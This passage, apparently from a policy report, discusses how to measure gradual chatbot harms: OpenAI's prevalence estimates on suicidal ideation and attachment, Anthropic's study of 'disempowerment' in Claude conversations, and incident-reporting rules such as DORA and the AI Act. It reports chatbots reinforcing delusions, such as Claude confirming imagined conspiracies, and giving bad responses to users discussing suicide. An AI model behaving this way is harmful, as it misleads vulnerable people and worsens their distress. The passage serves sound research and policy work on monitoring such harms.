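| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows can't be added together. The rows are also easy to confuse. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07 per cent, but that figure covers only psychosis and mania. Gomez and colleagues also merged the two categories, although their figure of 500,000 people a week roughly matches the second row alone.

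OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed descriptions of each sign, asking outside clinicians to review them, and using a detection system to flag conversations that matched. The company warns that small differences in method can change the results a lot when a problem is this rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide. A detector finds 900 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, which adds 999 people. The reported prevalence is 0.19 per cent, and more than half of the people flagged are false alarms. If engineers then halve the false alarms, the reported prevalence drops to 0.14 per cent, although the same number of users are planning suicide.

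OpenAI's attachment figure comes closest so far to measuring chatbot dependence, a harm for which many fields in the OECD's form were left empty. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations.

The suicide figure is harder to interpret as a measure of harm, because it describes the state people were in rather than what ChatGPT did to them. Many would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have been better off for talking about it. The figure is also a weekly share, so the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15 per cent, if the same people showed signs every week, to nearly 8 per cent, if different people did each week.

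### A week of Claude conversations

Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's own values.

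The researchers could rarely tell someone's true values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model first discarded conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of disempowerment, and on four conditions that might make it more likely, including attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Software grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

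Severe potential for distorting someone's view of reality was the most common of the three kinds, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. In some of these, Claude had assured people that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would be of this kind. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

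An overall average hides differences between topics. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of the total. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without making conversations about relationships any safer.

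The team also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had acted in a way that did not reflect their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and immediately regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

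Most of the people who adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which people had adopted false beliefs. A reporting system that relies on complaints would probably miss people who are pleased with the conversation that misled them.

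### Did it get worse?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not use them to compare December 2025 with earlier years. Instead, they sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps for longer, from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

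The rise may have causes other than a change in Claude. It roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it continued over several months. People may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings. Better models could even have caused a misleading increase. If Claude makes fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of rated conversations. A shift towards riskier subjects does not explain the whole rise, since the rate also rose within those subjects.

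Deleting old conversations protects people's privacy but makes slow changes harder to measure. A developer could avoid much of this conflict by measuring prevalence every month and keeping the totals after deleting the conversations. It would need to keep the same definitions or, if they change, measure some months under both the old and new ones.

### How much can outsiders check?

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but no new prevalence estimate. In August 2026, NPR multiplied that figure by the earlier estimate of 0.15 per cent to get 1.35 million people expressing suicidal plans or intent each week. The increase from 1.2 million reflects only the growth in users, since the calculation assumes that the share had not changed.

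In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. They spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 per cent talked to it for more than three hours without stopping, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. A few teenagers could use it very heavily and the average would still be this low. If 2 per cent spent three hours a day with a chatbot and the rest ten minutes, the average would be 13.4 minutes.

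Outsiders can test how a chatbot behaves, but test accounts cannot show how many real people are in distress. The non-profit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen accounts and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, to a teenager's conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that many of the tests may have ended before parental controls were fully active. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports more favourable results. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that a later model was less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

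Only the companies can measure prevalence from conversations, and they also choose the definitions. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a response was desirable. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a conversation that a person rated severe and Claude rated moderate would count as a success. The researchers published their instructions to the model, so another developer could apply the same definitions to its own users' conversations.

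Ranking the companies makes little sense without shared definitions. OpenAI's 0.15 per cent is a share of weekly users, while Anthropic's 0.076 per cent is a share of conversations and concerns a different problem. Someone who has ten troubling conversations in a week would add ten to Anthropic's count but only one to OpenAI's.

Surveys offer a more independent check, especially if researchers repeat them. RAND's survey found that the share of young people using chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13 per cent in early 2025 to 19 per cent in November. Most respondents found the advice helpful, so the survey measures exposure to possible harm rather than harm itself. Answers also depend on the question. NPR cites a survey in which three in ten adults used any digital tool for mental health, while another survey found that 35 per cent of adults under fifty used AI for mental health support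 every week.

In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the uncertainty on technology companies' deliberate secrecy. That criticism is fair, but a company that publishes a prevalence estimate also invites alarming headlines that its competitors can avoid by publishing nothing.

### Three reasons a count can rise

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* combines prevalence estimates with other public data to find out whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous or people are simply using them more. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use the systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely someone is to record the harm. If a database has ten incidents one year and sixty the next, use may have tripled and reporting doubled while the risk per use stayed the same.

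Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of miles driven or conversations held. Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use. The framework's first step is a question with four parts: a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count, and a timeframe. Its main example concerns chatbots and self-harm:

- **Subject:** conversations between people in the United States and conversational AI systems.
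- **Opportunity:** the person seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the system encourages those thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** 2024 compared with 2025.

A prevalence figure, unlike an incident form, doesn't require a named victim or a particular product, but it still requires something countable. To study rising loneliness this way, a researcher would have to choose a score on a loneliness questionnaire and count the people above it.

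The second step is to estimate harm and exposure for each period using the best available evidence, which the framework sorts into four tiers. The first tier is an authoritative source that measures the quantity directly. In the second, the analyst combines partial sources, and in the third, experts suggest a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst should give no estimate. The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

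Finally, the analyst places the harm in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: fewer people are exposed, but they fare worse |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating: safeguards seem to work, but could fail | Receding: continue as before |

If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is "unclassifiable". The categories don't show how large a harm is, so a receding harm could still be worse than an escalating one.

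### Two incidents, then 110,025

Mengesha and colleagues first tried to answer the self-harm question from incident databases. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The model also estimated how many cases of harm each entry described, for a total of two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Nearly all of that jump came from two of the twelve entries, both composite narratives, which describe a pattern across many cases instead of one event. One was about chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote various harms. The other was about OpenAI's own estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which was treated as one incident involving thousands of people. That estimate was of users in distress, but the question was how often a chatbot had responded badly to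 them.

The OECD's monitor had the opposite problem. It had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the team removed duplicates and composite narratives, only one person remained for 2024 and four for 2025. The 2025 count therefore ranges from four victims to more than 100,000, depending on how one treats a few entries.

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum, because the true harm cannot be smaller than what someone has already recorded. That works for individual deaths, but not for a language model's guess at the number of people behind a news story, which could be too high. Their search tool is supposed to give no trend if either year has fewer than three full matches. The AI Incident Database had only two for 2024, yet Mengesha and colleagues still cite its counts as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate.

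### Four million harmful conversations

The main estimate comes from other public figures, since nobody has published the number of harmful conversations. It takes four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18 per cent were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT received between 60 and 75 per cent of web traffic to the main AI chatbots. Scaling up to include its rivals gives about 34 million weekly users in the United States at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025.
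3. If 0.15 per cent of them discuss suicide or self-harm each week, that makes about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. The chatbot responds badly in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, in 20 per cent during August and September, and in 8 per cent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
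| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The paper inverts the last calculation, printing it as 3 divided by 1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is roughly right. There were more harmful conversations in 2025, although each conversation about suicide was much less likely to be harmful. Someone who looked only at total harm would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

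The framework therefore classifies the harm as mitigating, with a weight of 58.6 per cent, against 9.8 per cent for escalating and 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable. To get these weights, the team assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A program then drew many random values within those ranges and classified each draw.

On these assumptions, about 82 per cent of the draws are mitigating and 14 per cent escalating. The program subtracts the conflicting draws from the others, divides the remaining weight of about 68 per cent between the two categories, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". This is a reasonable way to express caution, but the resulting 58.6 per cent is easy to misread as the probability that chatbots became safer.

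### Which assumptions matter most?

The calculation uses ChatGPT's figures for every chatbot, including companion apps that teenagers favour and that tend to agree with their users. It also applies a share that OpenAI first published in October 2025 to every week since January 2024. If people became more willing to discuss suicide with chatbots during those two years, exposure more than tripled. RAND's survey and the growing vulnerability in Claude's rated conversations both make that plausible.

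The figure of 243 million weekly chatbot users is probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that about 249 million American adults use the internet, so nearly all of them would have to use a chatbot every week. Mills Rodrigo cites a survey in which 52 per cent of Americans used chatbots weekly, or about 135 million adults. Part of the difference may come from counting people once for each chatbot they use.

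None of these errors would have much effect on harm per conversation. The team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so a mistake in the number of users or in the 0.15 per cent changes both harm and exposure, and largely cancels out when one is divided by the other. The random draws ignore this connection by treating harm and exposure as independent. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 comes almost entirely from the fourth step, in which the team assumed how much ChatGPT had improved.

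Those assumptions rest on OpenAI's tests of "challenging" conversations, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its newer mental health tests around cases its existing models were handling poorly. The true share of bad responses in 2024 could easily have been far below 60 per cent, and the number of harmful conversations therefore far below 2.4 million. The tests also measured whether responses fully met OpenAI's own standards, and a response can fall short of those without encouraging self-harm.

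The size of the improvement is uncertain too. A fall in the rate of bad responses from 60 per cent to 8 per cent would be an 87 per cent reduction, but clinicians who compared the October 2025 model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide found only 52 per cent fewer bad responses. If bad responses had fallen by 52 per cent in August 2025 and stayed at that level, harm per conversation would have been about 0.43 for the year instead of 0.33. That is still below 0.60, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

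Yearly totals also hide changes within 2025. Calculated by month, the same inputs give roughly 650,000 harmful conversations in July but only 130,000 in December, well below the monthly average for 2024. If the team's assumptions are right, total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but had fallen sharply by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period, so a year is too long a period for a harm that changes whenever a company updates its model.

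### When someone has to report

The framework works much better for self-driving cars, because US regulators require certain companies to report crashes. The government recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and nearly twice as many, 1,021, in 2025. But the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. The framework gives this case a weight of 91 per cent for "mitigating".

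Even here, Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together the mileage from an industry association's yearly totals and from milestones announced by the robotaxi company Waymo. Requiring companies to report crashes is less useful if they don't also have to report miles driven. A full assessment would also subtract the crashes human drivers would have had on the same journeys. Similarly, a full assessment of chatbots would have to consider the people helped by a conversation.

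Three of the paper's five worked cases were unclassifiable. One concerned wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, for which the paper found only a few documented cases a year and no national count of police searches. Another concerned deepfake investment scams. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but older surveys suggest that only about one victim in twenty complains to the authorities or a consumer body. Nobody counts the people who saw a scam and ignored it. The third case, AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, also lacked a count of attempts, because failed attacks mostly go unrecorded.

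Mengesha and colleagues conclude that some harms, including their own self-harm case, are too common, or too diffuse and private, for individual incident reports to capture. They recommend using surveys and company data instead. To measure cumulative harm, the data would also have to follow the same people over time. Suppose someone has four conversations about suicide in one year and twelve in the next, while the chance of a bad response in each conversation falls from 60% to about 33%. They will still get more bad responses in the second year, an average of four instead of 2.4. Sharma and colleagues studied each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether this had happened to anyone.

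## Should a worsening trend trigger a report, or be measured outside incident systems?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to it. If a law required a report whenever users became too attached to a chatbot, OpenAI would have to report every week, and officials would soon stop paying attention. Without a reporting requirement, though, people outside the company might never learn if the share doubled.

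Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their flowchart on psychological harm. They propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which companies should report a harm when its rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. A tolerance is a level or rate of harm set in advance, and a company that exceeds it has to act or report.

### From definitions to a trigger

The proposal has three steps:

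1. Companies and regulators agree on what to count, which OpenAI and Anthropic have so far each decided for themselves.
2. Companies measure these harms continuously. What they have published so far are snapshots from research projects.
3. Regulators or companies set a baseline and a tolerance. A company then has to report a sudden rise above the baseline, a rise that lasts for a set period, or the crossing of a fixed level.

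The order matters, because without the first two steps each developer would in effect choose its own baseline. Gomez and colleagues point to Basel II, a set of international banking rules. Banks could monitor operational losses against tolerances only after they had agreed on loss categories and reported losses consistently.

A baseline also needs plenty of data. If a database records ten cases of a harm in a typical month, chance alone will push the count more than 20 per cent above that in about one month in five. If a company counted 600,000 cases a week, chance would rarely move its total by even half of one per cent. But only the large developers hold that much data, and Gomez and colleagues expect these developers would probably have to pool it.

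### What financial firms have to report

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out which failures are major incidents that firms must report. Apart from some malicious break-ins, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and crosses at least two of six thresholds. An incident crosses the client threshold, for example, if it affects more than 10 per cent of the people using the service, or more than 100,000 of them. It crosses the duration threshold if it lasts more than 24 hours or a critical service is down for more than two hours.

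The rule on combining related incidents, described earlier, is the part most relevant to cumulative harm. Suppose a bank has two million customers, and a bug locks 60,000 of them out of its payment app for 90 minutes in March. In May the same bug locks out a different 60,000 for another 90 minutes. Neither failure crosses a threshold alone, but together they affect 120,000 people and last three hours, which crosses two thresholds, so the bank has to report them as one major incident. EU cybersecurity law applies a very similar rule outside finance, which Springflod's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces.

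DORA's thresholds could also catch some diffuse harm, because one is based on the number of clients affected, however little each of them lost. If a bank's software overcharged a million customers by twenty cents each for a week, the bank would cross the thresholds for clients and duration. The €100,000 threshold for costs would help less, because it covers only the firm's own costs and losses. The customers' losses would count only if the bank refunded them.

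AI reporting rules copied from DORA would still not cover most slow harms. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event, or series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems. A companion chatbot that makes people dependent may be working as planned, and there may be no separate failures to group.

The AI Act has no rule as explicit as DORA's. Its nearest equivalent is the category of widespread infringements, which covers only unlawful conduct. Under part of the definition, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), a regulator could treat many small breaches as one if they have common features and the same operator commits them concurrently in at least three member states.

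Gomez and colleagues take the idea of a tolerance partly from the Bank of England. *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021), published by the Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority, explains how banks and insurers must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service. This is the maximum tolerable level of disruption, expressed at least partly as a length of time. To find it, a firm can imagine a longer and longer outage until it would threaten the firm itself or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. If that point comes after five days, the tolerance must be shorter than five days.

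This precedent only partly fits gradual harm. Firms have to assume that disruption will happen and decide beforehand how much is too much, which would be useful for a chatbot company too. But the Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to set a limit for a single disruption and ignore how often disruptions are likely to occur. A bank with a 24-hour tolerance could have a 23-hour outage every month without exceeding it. A limit of this kind would miss cumulative harm, which comes from repetition. Fraud, which Gomez and colleagues also mention, is a closer parallel. Banks expect some fraud every month, compare their losses with a baseline, and escalate when the losses exceed a tolerance.

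DORA's first year also shows that a count of incidents can be a poor measure of risk, even with numerical thresholds. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and financial markets. Their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents, more than 60 per cent of them at banks and other credit institutions. The ESAs warn that this number "per se is not a risk indicator". Many small banks share the same suppliers, so a single failure can generate dozens of reports. In another sector, one firm inflated the total by applying the criteria differently for a long period. The ESAs also left out about 15 per cent of the incidents notified that year because the final reports had not arrived in time. If any of these changed in 2026, the count would rise or fall even if the systems were just as reliable as before.

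### Four tests of the trigger

Suppose a regulator requires a company to report when a harm rises by more than 20 per cent. The regulator still has to decide whether to measure the share of users affected or the number of people affected, and whether to compare each year with the previous one or with a fixed starting point. The table applies three versions of the rule to four invented cases.

| Case | Share of users, compared with last year | Share of users, compared with first year | Number of people, compared with first year |
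|---|---|---|---|
| Users double while the share affected stays at 0.15% | No report | No report | Report |
| The share affected grows 10% a year while the number of users stays the same | No report | Report in year two | Report in year two |
| The harm is serious from the start and never changes | No report | No report | No report |
| The share affected doubles among teenagers, who are 5% of users | No report | No report | No report |

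In the first case, a chatbot grows from 400 million weekly users to 800 million. The number of people affected rises from 600,000 to 1.2 million, but their share of users stays the same. This is realistic, since ChatGPT's audience more than doubled during 2025. Clinics and crisis lines would have twice as many people to help, even though one could argue that no report is needed because the product is no more dangerous to each user than before.

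DORA deals with a similar difficulty by pairing the 10 per cent share with an absolute figure of 100,000 clients. According to the regulation, the absolute figure is aimed mainly at large firms, where an incident can affect a great many people without reaching 10 per cent. This works for an outage because the outage ends, but a chatbot with 1.2 million affected users a week would always be over a limit of 100,000. A limit on growth in the number of affected users avoids this permanent trigger.

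In the second case, the harm nearly doubles in seven years, as the share rises from 0.15 per cent to 0.29 per cent. A company that compared each year with the last would never see a rise of more than 10 per cent, so it would never have to report. If the baseline stayed fixed, the company would report in the second year, when the increase reached 21 per cent, but it would exceed the tolerance every year afterwards. A regulator could instead move the baseline only when a company reports. The company would then report in years two, four and six, each time after the harm had grown by another fifth.

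The third case resembles the hiring tool that caused older applicants to lose about 2,000 interviews a year. If the tool had the same bias from the day it went on sale, there would be no trend to detect, and only a fixed limit could catch it. That limit would have to be stricter than the four-fifths rule that US regulators use. The tool would satisfy that rule because it recommended 18 per cent of older applicants and 20 per cent of younger ones, a ratio of nine-tenths.

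In the fourth case, the share among teenagers doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 per cent, but the overall share rises only to about 0.16 per cent. The proposal by Gomez and colleagues includes changes in distribution, so it would cover this case if companies measured age groups separately. But each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the tests on pooled reports.

The tolerance can also be exceeded when nothing has changed for the users. In the earlier example, switching to the version of the detector with the higher false-alarm rate would raise the reported prevalence by about 36 per cent.

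A company also benefits from setting its baseline in an unusually bad year, because the harm can later return to that level without triggering a report. This is a good reason for someone else to choose the baseline period.

### Duties that apply without an incident

Article 72 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, whether or not anyone has reported an incident. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which incident forms rarely cover. The provider of the hiring tool therefore has a reason to ask employers for their interview results.

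But Article 72 does not set a threshold at which a provider must report a worsening trend, and it does not require the provider to publish its findings. It applies only to high-risk systems, so it leaves out most general-purpose chatbots and, for the same reasons as Article 73, will probably have little effect before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the models behind those chatbots. Measure 3.5 calls for companies to monitor their models after release, using methods such as user feedback, reporting channels and privacy-preserving log analysis. ISMS.online, a compliance company, lists this monitoring as part of systemic risk analysis, alongside testing the model and estimating the size of each risk.

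A company therefore monitors the harms it has identified as systemic risks. The Code names four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. A company could also classify emotional dependence as a systemic risk, but it would be judging its own product. The Code is also voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not enforce the rules behind it until 2 August 2026.

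The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further by requiring platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year (Article 34). These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider the service's design as well as its content. Platforms and search engines must also assess the risks before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

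The TikTok Lite case shows the duty working. TikTok launched the app in France and Spain in April 2024 with a programme that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened an investigation because it suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand. It did not have to find anyone the app had made ill. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

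The programme, however, was easier for a regulator to act on than most gradual harms because it was new and had a launch date. When an old feature slowly becomes more compelling, there is no launch to prompt a regulator to step in. Platforms also write their own assessments, and Article 34 does not prescribe a common measure of compulsive use, so a reader may be unable to compare two platforms or tell whether one has become worse since last year. A companion app with a few million users would fall outside the duty.

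### The case for widening incident systems

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own easily accessible channel. They examined healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and found gaps in systems that relied on only one or two of these kinds of reporting. Voluntary reporting in healthcare, for example, missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

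Pesticide monitoring is the best example of a broad system for tracking a diffuse harm. Pesticides can hurt the farm workers who spray them and, much later, people who eat the crops. Wei and Heim explain that in the United States, information about these harms comes from agricultural workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments, among others. No single source covers all the effects. Aviation has a similar but smaller system. A study cited in the longer edition of Wei and Heim estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation authority's reporting systems. At least ten other sources supplemented the main one.

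Human reports also catch failures that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Unlike a survey, a legal duty to report can also put pressure on companies to change what they do. Wei and Heim discuss a study which found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because firms became more careful.

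But more reporting channels do not necessarily admit more kinds of harm. Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as an event whose harm "can be directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. The users whom a chatbot made depressed in the earlier example could not show a direct link, however many channels they had. A wider system would probably receive more reports of wrong doses, wrongful arrests and fake images, but still miss a rise in depression from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Legislators would also have to change the definition to cover that rise.

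### The case for keeping them narrow

The opposite position is that incident systems should handle events, and that surveys, audits and official statistics should measure gradual harm. The main argument is that urgent reports can otherwise get lost. Wei and Heim warn that setting reporting thresholds too low will swamp the system with reports of doubtful value. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where staff have to check large numbers of automated alerts by hand.

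Suppose a state office receives four reports a year of stolen models or systems out of control. If legislators also required eight companies to report monthly on each of ten gradual harms, the office would receive 960 more reports a year, and only about one in 240 would be urgent. Separate channels would keep the urgent reports apart from the rest. The deadlines should also differ. DORA gives firms four hours to notify the authorities after classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, while a prevalence figure that has taken a year to change can wait until the end of the quarter.

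Past cases also favour measurement. Researchers used trials and health records to establish the danger of rofecoxib, and payroll data to find the gap in young people's employment. Wei and Heim support incident reporting in general, but they accept that other practices might achieve the same goals better, and they did not weigh the costs against the benefits.

But surveys and statistics also have gaps. A survey can measure loneliness, but it cannot show what a chatbot said to the people who responded. An auditor can examine the conversations only if the company gives access. Nobody has to act on the results either, which is a serious drawback if they show that one company's product is much worse than the others.

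The choice is partly about names, because a law could require companies to supply prevalence figures on a fixed schedule without calling them incident reports. The figures would arrive whether or not the harm was rising, so a regulator would not need a trigger to learn that the harm existed. The regulator would have to investigate when the figures exceeded a set tolerance. This would remove much of the problem of a trigger that is either always on or never on, but it would not settle where to set the tolerance.

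### The case for starting with security

McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, advised governments in June 2026 to begin by collecting only AI security incidents and to label them clearly as such. His reasons are mostly political. Governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally see this as in their interest. But powerful companies are likely to resist records of harm because they fear lawsuits. Governments could expand to other kinds of harm once they had built the capacity.

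He supports this with a case about a gradual harm, a trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026. About two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. Plaintiffs in a similar case against a chatbot company could try to use the company's monthly figures on dependence as evidence. The trial also shows that courts can deal with a slow harm without an incident report, though only after people have been hurt and at great expense.

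McGregor is optimistic about H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress that month. It would define terms including hazards, related concepts such as failure modes, and adverse events, and would create a path towards federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary reporting.

Starting with security is the most achievable of the three positions, but at first it would do nothing for cumulative or diffuse harms. It might do little for them later, because an agency that spends its first ten years on stolen models and hacked agents will hire security engineers and design its forms for them, while measuring dependence takes survey designers and psychologists. Security reporting is also less orderly than the argument suggests. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have imposed at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

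### Costs, privacy and custody of the data

Continuous measurement would cost a large developer relatively little, since many already run software that checks conversations for dangerous content. For a start-up with five employees, writing definitions and having clinicians review them could be a burden. DORA exempts the smallest firms from the monthly check for recurring incidents, and a rule for AI could do the same. The exemption would have to depend on the number of users, because a very small company can run a companion app that millions of people use.

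Privacy is a harder problem, because conversations that reveal dependence or suicidal thoughts are among the most private. Sidhu and colleagues point to research on identifying people in data even after companies have replaced their names or combined their records. Sampling would reduce the intrusion. At a prevalence of 0.15 per cent, a random sample of one million users would include about 1,500 affected people. That is enough to estimate the prevalence to within about 5 per cent of its value, so a company with 800 million users would not need to examine the conversations of the other 799 million. But a small sample would be less useful for comparing age groups, and following the same people over time to detect cumulative harm would mean keeping records that link their conversations.

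The company could send a regulator the number of users, the number flagged, the detector's error rate and the version of the definitions in use, without sending any of these conversations. An independent auditor could check a sample on the company's premises. The regulator would then hold only totals, which would be of little interest to a hacker.

There is a case for giving the figures to a body that cannot punish anyone. NASA runs the US system for confidential reports from aviation staff because it does not regulate airlines. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim also observe that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that might reflect badly on the regulators themselves. For chatbots, a statistics office or public health agency could collect the same figures from every developer and publish the trend.

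A trusted custodian is not enough if companies can decline to take part. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, modelled on the aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete more fiercely than airlines do over safety data and have been reluctant to share technical information about their models, so the law would probably have to require them to supply the figures.
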